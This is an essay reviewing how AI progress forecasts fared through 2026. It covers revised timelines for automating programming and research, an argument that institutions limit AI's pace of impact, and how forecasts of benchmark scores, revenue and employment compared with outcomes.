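They have revised their expectations in both directions. In February 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI had an even chance of automating programming by 2029, while Eli Lifland put the even-chance date in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo later moved his date to the middle of 2028, partly because a new Claude model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The dates changed little in August. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and within a week Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were all predicting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave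 a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They concluded that the model was wrong but weren't sure why. Several simpler methods also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these methods extend the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, though METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3.

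The authors deserve credit for publishing testable predictions and for saying when they were wrong. But anyone who relied on their dates would have had to change plans twice in 2026. The scenario has been more useful for identifying what to watch, such as how much AI speeds up research, than for predicting when things will happen.

### Institutions and the pace of change

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much we can learn about AI's effects on the world from a forecast of its capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend on people and organisations, which take time to change how they work. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that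 it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

The record supports them on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and none appeared, even though test scores rose much faster than they had predicted. Epoch's test is some evidence for the chasm, since models that solve extremely hard mathematical problems couldn't invent a training method worth using.

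Their argument is weaker for self-improvement, which requires change at a few unusually willing AI companies rather than at hospitals, schools or banks. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months. But even these companies depend on slower ones for chips, buildings and electricity, and governments could hold them back. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow development by much, yet they urge companies to do so. Their forecasts will turn out to be wrong if enough people believe them and act on them.

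### Which quantities people could forecast

Forecasters have done best when predicting scores on existing tests about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% against a score of 81%. These one-year errors were mostly modest, but over the longer periods that Todd examined, several forecasts were too low by a factor of two or more.

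Revenue was harder to predict, and the same survey's forecasts for 2025 were too low by about half. Forecasts of employment and economic output held up over 18 months, but most were forecasts of little change, which are usually right but fail when something does change. Predictions of particular discoveries were very poor, including the one by researchers who expected to wait until 2054. Nobody has yet shown any skill at predicting when AI will match or surpass people in general.

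People have only been able to score forecasts about quantities defined beforehand and systems that people were still directing. The boldest ones extend to the point where AI takes over its own research. After that, even a good estimate of *a* might stop applying, because it would come from research that people led. The tests also stop being able to measure large improvements at about that point. If a model scores 94% on FrontierMath, its successor can score at most six points higher, however much better it is.
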